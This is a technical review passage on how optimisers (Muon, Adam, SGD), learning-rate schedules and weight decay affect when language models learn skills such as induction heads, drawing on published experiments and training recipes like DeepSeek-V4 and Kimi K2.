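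In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network with seven input sources and seven output destinations on 14 of the 49 possible source-destination pairs. Each source represented the numbers 1 to 4 with its own set of vectors, and all the vectors passed through the same hidden matrix. SGD and idealised Muon both fitted the training data perfectly, but SGD learned a mapping that worked for all 49 pairs, while idealised Muon did poorly on the unseen ones.

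Under gradient descent, the shared mapping grows faster here than a solution that serves only one combination, because every combination contributes to the shared mapping's gradient. Orthogonalisation removes this speed advantage.

Learning the stronger feature first can also make SGD less accurate than other optimisers. Dragutinović and colleagues added one pixel to each training image of a handwritten digit, at a position that revealed the correct label. They trained a small convolutional network on these images and tested it on images without the pixel. At the standard brightness, SGD achieved a higher peak accuracy than Muon or Adam, because it relied on the shape of the digit for longer. With a sufficiently bright pixel, Muon did better than SGD. This fits the theory if the pixel had become the stronger feature.

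### Plateaus under Adam

Adam also tends to equalise the speed of learning. Dragutinović and colleagues note that in a simplified linear network, a version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient follows the same equations as idealised Muon. One might therefore expect Adam to have no plateaus.

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) studies abrupt learning in small transformers. In its main task, the model receives 16 numbers and outputs the first one, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. Gopalani and Hu trained a one-layer model using Adam with a constant learning rate of 0.0001, no weight decay and 256 new sequences per step. The model soon learned to copy the first number, but its loss barely fell between steps 50 and 150 before dropping suddenly.

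During the plateau, attention gradually moved to the two numbers needed for each sum. Multiplying the attention at these positions by 10 shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. Starting with the finished attention pattern almost removed the plateau, while starting with finished MLPs or embeddings did not. Learning where to attend was therefore the main bottleneck.

SGD produced a similar plateau at η = 0.1, and lower learning rates typically made it much longer. So with both optimisers, learning is abrupt and the model learns an easier part of the task early. Gopalani and Hu did not test Muon, so their experiments do not show whether it would shorten the plateau.

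### Noise from small batches

Theories of equal-rate learning usually use the exact gradient over all the data, while real training uses random batches. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show that random batches can make networks trained with Muon learn skills one after another again.

Gradient noise can make a sign-based optimiser move components at different speeds. Suppose two components have gradients of 0.4 and 0.1. An optimiser that keeps only the sign moves both by the same amount. With random noise of standard deviation 1 added to each gradient, the sign is often wrong, and its average over many steps is 0.31 for the first component and 0.08 for the second. The first component then moves almost four times as fast as the second, close to the ratio of their gradients.

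Jacobs and Burkholz derive the average motion of idealised Muon in a two-layer linear network under strong noise:

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = \sqrt{\sigma}\,(s-\sigma)$$

The time t is rescaled to absorb the amount of noise. The table applies this equation to the earlier example with s = 4 and s = 1. Times are comparable only within a row:

| Method | Strong component half learned | Weak component half learned | Weak component's progress when the strong one is half learned |
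|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.1% |
| Idealised Muon, exact gradient | 1.4 | 0.7 | 100% |
| Idealised Muon, strong noise | 0.9 | 1.7 | 18% |

With noise, the strong component again finishes first, but the two still overlap, with no long plateau between them. Depth increases the separation because, with L layers, √σ becomes $\sigma^{1-1/L}$, and the equation approaches the one for gradient descent with two layers as L grows.

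Jacobs and Burkholz found that when Muon without momentum was used to reconstruct a matrix, it learned the components together on the full dataset but one at a time with small batches. In vision transformers and language models, smaller batches gave features with a lower effective rank, a measure of how many directions the features use. This agrees with the theory, though effective rank does not show the order in which a network learned its skills.

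Noise does not fully explain the conflicting results. Dragutinović and colleagues used random batches, with 512 sequences per step in the cycle task and 14 examples in the task with shared representations, and Muon or its idealised version still failed to generalise in both tasks. They did not vary the batch size, so it would be useful to test a smaller batch in the cycle task.

### Rare facts and transferable features

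Learning everything at the same rate is an advantage when the skills have little in common. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter language model to answer questions about over 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Muon, Adam and SGD all did well on the people who appeared often. On those who appeared rarely, Muon did clearly better than Adam, and SGD did worst.

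Their theory models a single matrix that stores facts. If 20% of the facts account for 80% of the examples, each common fact appears 16 times as often as a rare one, and the first step of gradient descent is 16 times as large for the common fact. Muon takes nearly equal steps for all facts. Simplified Adam can behave either way, depending on how the embeddings represent the facts.

No rule connects one person's birthday to another's, so a network gains nothing by learning the common facts first. But in the cycle task, one rule covers all the skips, and learning each skip separately can keep the network from learning that rule. The two findings are compatible because whether equal learning helps depends on the structure of the data.

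How experimenters measure generalisation also matters. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two image classifiers, with 11 and 22 million parameters, and two language models, with 124 and 354 million. They tuned the learning rate and schedule separately for each optimiser and reported results over three seeds. Muon performed best on average on corrupted images and on text with typing errors. Its image features also matched or outperformed those from Adam and SGD on all four new classification tasks, and its language models had lower loss than Adam's after fine-tuning on instructions.

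For these transfer tests, Ruan and colleagues trained a new classifier on the image features or fine-tuned the whole language model. Many different features are useful when the model can learn from new training examples which ones to use. The cycle task provides no such examples, so the model has to apply what it has already learned to an unseen skip. Features that transfer well with further training may therefore fail this kind of test.

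Part of Muon's advantage may also come from faster training. Ruan and colleagues trained with each optimiser for the same number of steps, so a model trained with Muon could do better on corrupted text simply because it had learned more by the end.

The baselines also differ. Dragutinović and colleagues mainly compare Muon with SGD, though Adam failed on the unseen skip too. Studies of language models mostly compare Muon with Adam, because SGD trains such models poorly. Even where SGD is practical, it does not always produce the simplest features. In Ruan and colleagues' 22-million-parameter vision transformer, the effective rank averaged 1.9 for Adam, 3.4 for SGD and 6.9 for Muon.

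For language models, the practical choice is between AdamW and Muon. The failures of the alternatives to SGD in the cycle task are weak evidence about which of these two generalises better. The evidence is weaker still because the cycle model had only a few thousand weights and lacked components that every standard language model has.

Wang and colleagues also tested which parts of a language model benefit from Muon. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on web text for 10,000 steps, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest:

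| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.924 |
| Query and key | 3.893 |
| Value and output | 3.764 |
| Value, output and MLP | 3.586 |
| All attention and MLP matrices | 3.565 |

Using Muon only for the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, gave 9% of the full improvement, while using it only for the value, output and MLP matrices gave 94%. Most of Muon's benefit came from the weights that store and pass on information, whereas the bottleneck in the plateaus Gopalani and Hu studied was learning where to attend. The percentages are based on losses at the end of a fixed run, so they don't show whether any attention head formed earlier under Muon.

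## Induction heads in language-model pretraining

Language models form induction heads while learning from ordinary text, early in training runs that use learning-rate warmup and decay, along with weight decay. Aoyama and colleagues measured the timing in detail, but they varied the batch size, context length and model size, not the optimiser settings, so we can only infer what effect those settings have.

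### Could the schedule cause the jump?

In Olsson and colleagues' small models, the jump began during warmup and appeared as a bump in the loss curve. Weight decay also dropped in these runs at step 4,750, after about 5 billion tokens. This left a slight kink in every loss curve, but the heads had already formed by then.

Their altered architecture, in which even one-layer models showed the jump, provides better evidence that the schedule did not trigger it. It mixes the key at each position j, which other positions use to decide whether to attend to it, with the key before it:

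$$k_j' = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. The altered models had the same training schedule as the ordinary ones, but the jump came earlier in the two-layer version. If a scheduled change had triggered the jump, its timing would not have depended on the architecture.

The warmup could still have delayed the jump in all of these models, but Olsson and colleagues did not vary it.

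### A formula for the number of updates

Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of updates U before the prefix-matching score begins to rise:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. They fitted the formula to 35 models. They trained 29 of these themselves, with 50, 125 or 350 million parameters. The other six, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, came from Pythia, a family of public language models.

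For batches of 16 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, the formula gives

$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{2.79 \times 73.5} \approx 2{,}800$$

Each update uses 16,384 tokens, so the heads should begin to form after about 46 million tokens. Aoyama and colleagues measured six configurations with three seeds each. The table compares the formula with their averages, converted from logarithms:

| Batch size | Context length | Predicted updates | Measured updates | Measured tokens |
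|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

The formula captures the trend, but its prediction for one configuration is off by more than a third. The correlation of 0.986 that Aoyama and colleagues report between predicted and observed token counts overstates the fit. The number of tokens equals U × B × C, and B × C ranged from about 500 to 2 million, so the two counts would correlate strongly even if U were constant. In their test on models left out of the fit, the formula explained 77–93% of the variance in the number of updates on a logarithmic scale.

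The exponents are also uncertain. A separate fit to the six configurations in the table gave a batch-size exponent of −0.47 instead of −0.37. Timing the rise in accuracy at completing repeated pairs, instead of the rise in the prefix-matching score, gave exponents of −0.59 for batch size and −0.80 for context length. At a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, that fit puts the rise in accuracy at about 9,200 updates, more than three times as late as the rise in the prefix-matching score.

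Doubling the context length reduces the predicted number of updates by 35% but increases the number of tokens by 30%. By contrast, longer contexts delayed induction heads in the synthetic task that Muşat and colleagues analysed. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that in natural text, a longer context supplies more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, but also adds distractors that make the right token harder to find. The first two effects seem to outweigh the third in most of their runs.

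### Why larger batches need fewer updates

Gradient noise offers a simple explanation for why larger batches bring induction heads forward in updates but delay them in tokens. Averaging over B sequences reduces the noise in the gradient from σ to σ/√B. If this is still much larger than the signal g, Adam divides the signal by roughly the size of the noise, so on average a weight moves per update by

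$$\eta\,\frac{g}{\sigma/\sqrt{B}} = \eta\sqrt{B}\,\frac{g}{\sigma}$$

Quadrupling the batch size then doubles the progress per update, so half as many updates are needed but twice as many tokens. This corresponds to a batch exponent of −0.5, close to the −0.47 for the six configurations and somewhat steeper than the −0.37 for all 35 models.

Once the batch is large enough for the signal to exceed the noise, each weight moves by about η per update, and averaging over more examples reduces the number of updates very little. The measurements show this levelling off. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 reduced the number of updates by only 16%, whereas the fitted formula predicts 40%. Aoyama and colleagues also attribute this to diminishing gains in gradient quality.

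If this explanation is right, raising η should speed up induction-head formation much as enlarging a small batch does, as long as training stays stable. Context length has a steeper exponent than batch size, probably because longer passages also contain more repetitions.

Forming induction heads earlier did not always produce a better model. With a context of 1,024 tokens, the final validation loss fell as the batch size increased from 4 to 64 and rose at larger sizes, even though the heads continued to form after fewer updates. All runs used a billion tokens, so those with larger batches had fewer updates in which to learn everything else. Larger batches also produced weaker induction heads, with lower prefix-matching scores at the end of training.

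### The settings that stayed fixed

Aoyama and colleagues trained all 29 of their models with a peak learning rate of 0.0005 and a weight decay of 0.1. The learning rate warmed up over the first 1% of each run, then followed a cosine decay. The constant $e^{13.26}$ therefore reflects these settings and might change with a different learning rate.

The same caution applies to their experiments on whether induction heads form at all. They trained 60 models with a context of 64 tokens on text in which they controlled the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token and how often such a repeat is followed by the same token as before. When 10% of tokens were repeats, heads formed if at least 30% of the repeats had the same continuation, but not if only 10% or 20% did. In grokking, similar boundaries depend partly on weight decay and the length of the run, but they did not vary either in these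 experiments.

We can estimate how far the warmup and weight decay had progressed when the heads formed. The next table is arithmetic from the published settings, not a result that Aoyama and colleagues report. It assumes decoupled weight decay, for which the decay timescale at the peak learning rate is 1/(0.0005 × 0.1) = 20,000 updates. The last column is the reduction in the weights that decay alone would cause:

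| Batch size and context | End of warmup (updates) | Heads form (updates) | Summed learning rate | Shrinkage from decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 64 | 9,800 | 20,300 | 7.7 | 54% |
| 16 × 256 | 2,400 | 6,700 | 2.8 | 24% |
| 16 × 1,024 | 610 | 3,200 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 16 × 2,048 | 310 | 2,900 | 1.4 | 13% |
| 128 × 1,024 | 76 | 970 | 0.46 | 5% |
| 512 × 1,024 | 19 | 810 | 0.35 | 3% |

In the two runs with the largest batches, the heads formed within 5% of a decay timescale, too early for decay alone to have shrunk the weights much. Weight decay is therefore unlikely to control when induction heads form in the way it controls when grokking occurs, where the delay typically lasts at least one decay timescale. In the run with the smallest batch and context, however, the heads took about a full timescale to form. Varying λ in such a run would have the best chance of revealing an effect.

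The learning-rate warmup may confound the formula. It lasted 10 million tokens in every run, which is 19 updates with the largest batches but 9,800 with the smallest. In the smallest configuration, it took up almost half the time before the heads formed. Its effect on the fit seems small, though, because replacing the number of updates with the summed learning rate changes the context exponent between the first and third rows only from −0.67 to −0.60.

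The formula does poorly on the small models of Olsson and colleagues, which were not part of the fit. They used about a million tokens per step and a context of 8,192 tokens, which implies batches of 128 sequences. The formula predicts that heads begin to form after about 360 updates, or 0.4 billion tokens, but the jump came at 1 to 3 billion tokens. Their warmup lasted about 1,430 steps, which may have contributed to the delay. Their context was also four times the longest in the fit, and they recorded the range of the jump rather than its first bend.

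### Does model size really not matter?

Aoyama and colleagues found no effect of model size on when induction heads form. When they included size in the fit, its exponent was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.13. Given this interval, the largest Pythia model, which is about a hundred times the size of the smallest, could still take anywhere from 0.55 to 1.8 times as long to form heads.

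Above 350 million parameters, all the evidence comes from Pythia. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained every size on the same data in the same order, with batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. They wanted to make the sizes as comparable as possible, but they still gave larger models lower learning rates. The table shows the six models in the fit. Width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model:

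| Pythia model | Width | Peak learning rate | Width × learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 512 | 0.001 | 0.51 |
| 160 million | 768 | 0.0006 | 0.46 |
| 410 million | 1,024 | 0.0003 | 0.31 |
| 1 billion | 2,048 | 0.0003 | 0.61 |
| 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 0.00016 | 0.41 |
| 6.9 billion | 4,096 | 0.00012 | 0.49 |

The learning rate falls by a factor of 8.3 from the smallest model to the largest. Larger models might therefore form induction heads sooner than smaller ones at the same learning rate, but their lower rates may cancel this advantage.

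The last column shows how such a cancellation could arise. Adam changes each weight by up to about η per step, and each output of a layer is a sum with one weighted term per input. If the weight changes all push an output in the same direction, it changes in proportion to width × η. This product stays within a factor of two across the six models, while η varies much more. The learning rates may therefore have kept the outputs of all six models changing at similar speeds.

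The models that Aoyama and colleagues trained avoid this confound because they all used the same learning rate. They had 2, 12 or 24 layers, but their width only ranged from 768 to 1,024. The results therefore suggest that depth has little effect up to 350 million parameters, but they provide little evidence about width.

Pythia's warmup makes the comparison harder still. It lasted for the first 1,430 of 143,000 steps. With Pythia's batch size and context length, the formula predicts that induction heads begin to form at about step 390, when the learning rate had reached only 27% of its peak. By then, weight decay of λ = 0.1 would have shrunk the weights by only 0.5%, even in the 70-million-parameter model.

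The exact step is uncertain because the nearest public checkpoints are at steps 256, 512 and 1,000. A 30% change in timing could easily go unnoticed between two of them.

### Summed learning rate as a clock

Comparing runs with different learning rates requires a measure of progress that accounts for η. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, use the summed learning rate, which they call dynamic time:

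$$\tau(t) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t}\eta_{t'}$$

With small steps, runs with different learning rates should pass through the same states at the same τ, as in the earlier example with three weights.

The paper tested this on a small model whose softmax learned to copy how a fixed "teacher" model selected among eight matrices. Under SGD, runs with learning rates of 1, 3 and 33 followed nearly the same curves when plotted against τ. Runs under Adam with rates from 0.001 to 0.1 also lined up well. In a larger version with a second softmax, the match under Adam was looser.

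For Pythia, they estimated the loss that would remain after unlimited training and subtracted it from the measured loss. Plotted against τ, the remaining loss of all eight model sizes fell along roughly the same curve, in proportion to $\tau^{-1/3}$. They explain the exponent by the difficulty of making a softmax choose decisively:

1. Let β be the spread of the scores that enter the softmax. A larger β concentrates the probability on fewer options.
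2. When β is already large, most of the error comes from inputs where the best two options are nearly tied. The share of such inputs shrinks in proportion to 1/β, and so does the loss.
3. The gradient with respect to β is then proportional to 1/β², so dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β². Solving this gives β ∝ $\tau^{1/3}$, and the loss falls as $\tau^{-1/3}$.

Halving the remaining loss therefore takes eight times as much summed learning rate. In Pythia-12B, the scores of some attention heads grew at about this rate late in training, but the output layer's scores did not. This suggests that attention can keep sharpening for most of a run. However, Liu and colleagues left the earliest checkpoints out of their fits, so their results do not show whether τ also predicts when induction heads form.

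During a warmup of W steps, the learning rate at step t is $\eta_{\text{peak}}\,t/W$, so

$$\tau(t) \approx \frac{\eta_{\text{peak}}\,t^2}{2W}$$

If a mechanism needs a fixed τ to form and forms during warmup, halving the peak learning rate multiplies the number of steps it takes by √2, or about 1.4. Doubling the length of the warmup has the same effect. At a constant learning rate, halving the rate would double the number of steps.

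If Pythia's 70-million-parameter model starts forming heads at step 390, then by this calculation the 6.9-billion-parameter model would reach the same τ at about step 1,130, because its peak learning rate is 8.3 times lower. That corresponds to a model-size exponent of 0.23, which is outside the confidence interval that Aoyama and colleagues found. A fixed τ therefore probably does not determine the timing across model sizes. The product of width and learning rate fits their result better. This evidence is limited because it comes from six models with few checkpoints at the relevant stage.

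Summed learning rate, τ, does not reliably predict when induction heads form across batch sizes and context lengths either. In the six configurations above, τ at formation ranged from 0.35 to 7.7. This variation is expected if noise slows learning, because Adam then makes less useful progress for the same τ when batches are small.

τ is most useful for comparing runs that differ only in their learning rate or schedule, as in Wang's grokking experiment with AdamW. Even these comparisons fail if the learning rate is too high for stable training, as it probably was in some of Maitra and colleagues' runs.

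### Early heads and final heads

A model can have induction heads throughout training while the particular heads change. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, three public models that use about a billion parameters per token. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, but it sends each token through only some of them. Xu examined up to ten checkpoints per model, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

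At each checkpoint, Xu tested every head on 2,000 synthetic sequences in which a pair A B appears among filler tokens and A appears again later. A head counted as an induction head if its attention to B was more than 50 times its typical attention to other positions. Induction heads and the heads that record the previous token formed within the first 0.3–2.1% of training in all three models.

These percentages correspond to very different numbers of tokens because the runs had very different lengths. For Pythia, 2.1% is about 6 billion tokens. Xu dates the induction heads to 23 billion tokens in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE. The OLMoE figure is an upper limit, since that model's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens.

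OLMo's figure is harder to reconcile with the formula for the number of updates. OLMo used about 2.1 million tokens per update. With a context of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, the formula predicts that heads begin to form within 400 updates, or less than a billion tokens, but Xu dates them to step 11,000. Part of the gap arises because Aoyama and colleagues record when heads begin to form, while Xu counts heads only once they are strongly selective. The data, architecture and learning rate may also matter, but this comparison cannot separate their effects.

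About two-thirds of the heads in the final induction circuit were already identifiable early in training, but the early and final circuits shared only 29–33% of their combined heads. These figures can both be true if the early circuit contains many heads that later drop out. For example, if 8 of 12 final heads were present early, alongside 12 others, the two circuits would share 8 of 24 distinct heads, or a third.

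Xu removed groups of heads to find out what had happened to those that no longer met the criterion for an induction head. Some had become attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token whatever the text, and the model no longer depended on them for induction. Others had come to attend to earlier copies of the current token, and removing them still harmed the model's ability to complete repeated patterns.

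This turnover complicates any comparison of optimisers. If models trained with AdamW and Muon ended up with different induction heads, those heads might have formed at different times, or different heads might have replaced the same early ones. Experimenters would need to measure every head throughout training and test whether the model can complete the pattern.

Attention sinks spread much later than induction heads formed. They made up half of all heads only after 264 billion tokens in OLMo and 419 billion in OLMoE. In OLMo, their share rose from 7% to 70% between two consecutive checkpoints. Xu describes this as a sharp transition, but the checkpoints are 70,000 steps apart, so the change may have been gradual.

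### Why public checkpoints cannot isolate the optimiser

Public checkpoints show when induction heads formed in a particular run, but not when they would have formed with other settings. Within Pythia, the peak learning rate changes only when the model size changes, so we cannot separate their effects. Analysing more checkpoints would show more precisely when the heads formed in each model, but would not remove this confound.

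Xu treats Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B as a comparison of training data because both are dense models of similar size. But OLMo trained on ten times as many tokens, has twice as many attention heads and uses a different variant of the transformer. Any of these, or the optimiser settings, could explain a difference in when induction heads form. Some models' checkpoints also start too late to show the heads forming. OLMo's first checkpoint is at 2 billion tokens, and a head that forms as early as the formula predicts would already exist by then.

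A direct test would train the same model on the same data from the same initial weights, changing one optimiser setting at a time. It would need several seeds and frequent checkpoints around the time induction heads form. The runs could be short, because a 50-million-parameter model with batches of 128 sequences and a context of 1,024 tokens forms these heads after about 127 million tokens. Each run could stop soon afterwards, as long as the learning rate up to that point followed the schedule for the full run.

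Such a test could distinguish the explanations above. If τ is fixed, warmup is very short and training is stable, halving η should double the number of updates before the heads form. But if the original rate is too high for stable learning, halving it could make the heads form earlier. Changing λ from 0.1 to zero should make little difference in this configuration if decay acts only by shrinking the weights, because decay at λ = 0.1 would have shrunk them by only about 5%. Replacing AdamW with Muon would require a separate search for the best learning rate.

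## Learning-rate decay, weight decay and Muon in large-model training

Induction heads form in the first few per cent of pretraining. A large model then trains for hundreds of thousands more steps, while weight decay keeps shrinking its weights and the learning rate eventually falls. A few developers publish enough detail to estimate what these settings do over a full run.

### Published training recipes

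DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases the weights of its models, describes two of them in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and a third in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, of which each token uses 13 billion and 49 billion. DeepSeek trained all three models with Muon, a momentum of 0.95 and λ = 0.1. The learning rate η rose over the first 2,000 steps, stayed at its peak for most of the run, then fell tenfold along a cosine curve:

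| Model | Peak learning rate | Tokens per step | Training tokens | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 0.00027 | Up to 75.5 million | 32 trillion | At least 424,000 |
| V4-Pro | 0.0002 | Up to 94.4 million | 33 trillion | At least 350,000 |
| V4.1-Flash | 0.00026 | 100.6 million | 45 trillion | 447,000 |

The step counts are the training tokens divided by the batch size. They are minimums for the two V4 models, because DeepSeek began with smaller batches and does not say how quickly it enlarged them. It also does not say when the learning rate of these two models began to fall.

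Moonshot AI trained *Kimi K2* (2025), a trillion-parameter model, on 15.5 trillion tokens with a variant of Muon. According to *kimi K2*, an outside summary, the learning rate stayed at 0.0002 for the first 10 trillion tokens and then followed a cosine curve. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* lists GLM-5 and Qwen3.8-Flash as other models trained with Muon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not normally publish the optimiser settings of their flagship models, so the open recipes may not be typical of the field.

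In smaller models, *Muown* (2026) compared weight decays of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 for Muon and found 0.1 best. At V4.1-Flash's peak learning rate, a weight decay of 0.1 gives a decay timescale of about 38,000 steps, compared with 1,000 in Nanda and colleagues' modular addition runs.

These recipes also use a different version of Muon from most grokking experiments. Orthogonalising the update of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix leaves entries with a typical size of about 1/64, or 0.016. DeepSeek rescales them to about 0.18, close to the typical size in an AdamW update, so that it can reuse learning rates tuned for AdamW.

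For the V4 models, DeepSeek also orthogonalises more accurately, with eight of the usual Newton–Schulz iterations followed by two of a different kind:

$$s \;\to\; 2s - 1.5\,s^3 + 0.5\,s^5$$

The usual iterations leave singular values between about 0.7 and 1.1. The new formula turns a value of 0.70 into 0.97 and then into 1.000. The greater precision might improve stability, since Wang's networks lost accuracy after grokking more often when the orthogonalisation was rough.

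Large Muon runs need protection against attention scores that grow without limit. Kimi gives the rule used for K2, which compares the largest attention score at each step with a preset threshold and scales scores down by the factor

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\text{threshold}}{\text{largest score}},\, 1\right)$$

With a threshold of 100 and a largest score of 125, the factor is 0.8. DeepSeek instead normalises the queries and keys before computing attention. Both methods limit how sharply a head can attend, so they could affect attention heads directly. Comparing one of these models with an AdamW model that has no such limit would therefore not isolate the optimiser's effect.

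### Weight decay over a full run

The published settings fix the whole schedule of V4.1-Flash, so we can add up η over the run. Multiplying the sum by λ gives the number of decay timescales:

| Stage | Steps | Summed learning rate | Decay timescales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmup | 2,000 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Constant at the peak | 276,000 | 71.8 | 7.2 |
| Cosine decay | 119,000 | 17.1 | 1.7 |
| Constant at a tenth of the peak | 50,000 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

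The total is about nine timescales. Decay alone would shrink the initial weights by a factor of about 8,000, and it shrinks every later update too. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the final weights as a weighted sum of all the updates. If $u_i$ is the update at step i before multiplication by the learning rate, its contribution to the weights at the last step T is

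$$-\eta_i\, u_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{T} (1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

Bergsma and colleagues applied this to AdamW, but the algebra is the same for Muon with decoupled weight decay. In V4.1-Flash, an update made after 14 trillion tokens keeps 0.4% of its size by the end of the run. An update made after 28 trillion tokens, when η starts to fall, keeps 16%, and one made after 34 trillion keeps 58%. Updates from the middle of the cosine stage contribute most to the final weights, because they are still fairly large and decay little afterwards.

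The updates that formed a mechanism early in training cannot preserve it on their own. If the final model has induction heads, later gradients must have kept rebuilding them. This is consistent with the turnover of heads that Xu observed.

Weight decay has had little time to act when induction heads first form. Xu dated OLMo's induction heads to step 11,000, and by that step V4.1-Flash had gone through about a quarter of its weight-decay timescale. It is unclear whether V4.1-Flash formed its heads during warmup. The 2,000 warmup steps cover 201 billion tokens, many more than any of Xu's three models needed, but 2,000 updates may be too few, because very large batches do little to reduce the number of updates needed. Either way, the heads probably formed long before the learning rate began to fall at step 278,000.

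### What decay does when data hardly repeat

In grokking experiments, the network trains on the same few thousand examples many times, and weight decay weakens the answers it has memorised. Large models train on most texts only about once. DeepSeek's corpus for V4, for example, contains more than 32 trillion tokens, and V4-Flash trained on 32 trillion and V4-Pro on 33 trillion. Weight decay therefore has much less memorisation to remove in large models, and its benefit probably has a different source.

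One possibility is that it keeps later updates effective. Let N be the norm of a weight matrix and U the norm of the optimiser's update before multiplication by η. If each update is at right angles to the weights, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$N_{t+1}^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2 N_t^2 + \eta^2U^2$$

Without decay, N grows at every step. An update of the same size then turns the weights through an ever smaller angle, as if η were falling. With decay, growth and shrinkage balance when

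$$N^2 \approx \frac{\eta U^2}{2\lambda}, \qquad \frac{\eta U}{N} \approx \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

At the peak learning rate of V4.1-Flash, each step would change the weights by about 0.7% of their norm. When η falls tenfold, the norm shrinks too slowly to compensate, so by the same equation, each step would change the weights by about 0.1% of their norm by the end of the run. These figures are rough because momentum makes successive updates similar.

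Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether weight decay affects the loss in any other way. They define the effective learning rate as η/N. In their first experiment, they trained a 124-million-parameter model four times, with a learning rate that rose steadily, fell steadily, oscillated or followed the usual warmup-stable-decay schedule. At every step they rescaled the weights so that η/N was the same in all four runs.

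The loss curves almost coincided, with average differences of about 0.002 nats. Changing only the random initial weights made a difference of 0.011 nats, and changing only the order of the data made a difference of 0.016. The average difference never reached 0.005 nats in 26 such comparisons, which covered AdamW, Muon and a sign-based optimiser and models of up to a billion parameters.

The result depends on the architecture. In the 124-million-parameter model, the difference rose from 0.0023 to 0.0052 when Liu and colleagues stopped normalising the queries and keys. It reached 0.018 when they also fixed the trainable scale factors in the other normalisation layers. The second change makes the network less sensitive to the size of its weights, so one would have expected a closer match. Why the loss follows η/N so closely remains unexplained.

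Liu and colleagues then tested weight decay by comparing AdamW runs with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0, which normally have clearly different loss curves. They raised the learning rate of the run without decay as its weights grew, so that its η/N matched that of the run with decay. The two loss curves then differed by only 0.005 on average. This is good evidence that decay affects the loss of these models mainly through the effective learning rate. However, Liu and colleagues point out that models with the same loss may have different weights and internal features.

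Weight decay therefore plays a different role here than in grokking. In modular addition, it changes which solution the network uses, whereas in nearly single-pass pretraining, a suitable learning-rate schedule can reproduce most of its effect on the loss. Varying λ in a language model therefore also varies the effective learning rate, and that alone could explain a change in when a mechanism forms.

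### Benefits that appear only later

Weight decay often makes a language model worse for most of a training run but better at the end. Liu and colleagues explain this by splitting the loss into a part that training cannot remove and two others. One falls as the model learns, at a rate set by the summed effective learning rate. The other comes from gradient noise and increases with the effective learning rate.

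Suppose weight decay reduces the first part by 0.03 nats but increases the second by 0.05. The loss is then 0.02 nats higher than without weight decay. If the learning rate later falls far enough for the noise to fade in both runs, the run with weight decay ends up with a loss 0.03 nats lower, an advantage it had already gained while its loss was still higher.

Liu and colleagues tested this by changing the length of the final stage. They trained a 135-million-parameter model with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, using λ = 0 or 0.1. The run with λ = 0.1 still had the higher loss at the end when the learning rate fell over the last 10% of training, but it overtook the other run and finished with the lower loss when the learning rate fell over the last 30%. This is what the explanation predicts, but they report no repeats with different seeds, and small differences in final loss between single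 runs can be due to chance.

The large runs resemble the longer version. V4.1-Flash spent 38% of its tokens with a falling or low learning rate, and K2 about 35%.

Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, found an even larger reversal when they switched weight decay off partway through training. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters for 28,000 steps, with a weight decay of λ = 0.15 for the first 44% of the run and none after that. When weight decay ended, the loss was 0.26 nats higher than in a run without it. The loss fell below that run's only after 73% of training, and finished 0.028 nats lower.

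The learning rate was constant for the first 90% of this run, so its decline cannot have caused the crossover. But the effective learning rate, η/N, was falling because the weights grew back after weight decay stopped. Their norms were 12–16% of those in the other run when weight decay ended and 60–66% at the end of training. The result therefore fits the explanation of Liu and colleagues if η is replaced by η/N.

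Memorisation is an unlikely explanation. Training used about a million tokens per step and 29 billion in total, drawn from a sample of 100 billion, so no tokens had to be repeated.

In models with 162 million, 405 million and 1.4 billion parameters, applying weight decay for 10% of the run lowered the final loss when it began at the start of training, but raised it when it began 60% of the way through. Late weight decay makes the steps larger relative to the weights when they should be getting smaller.

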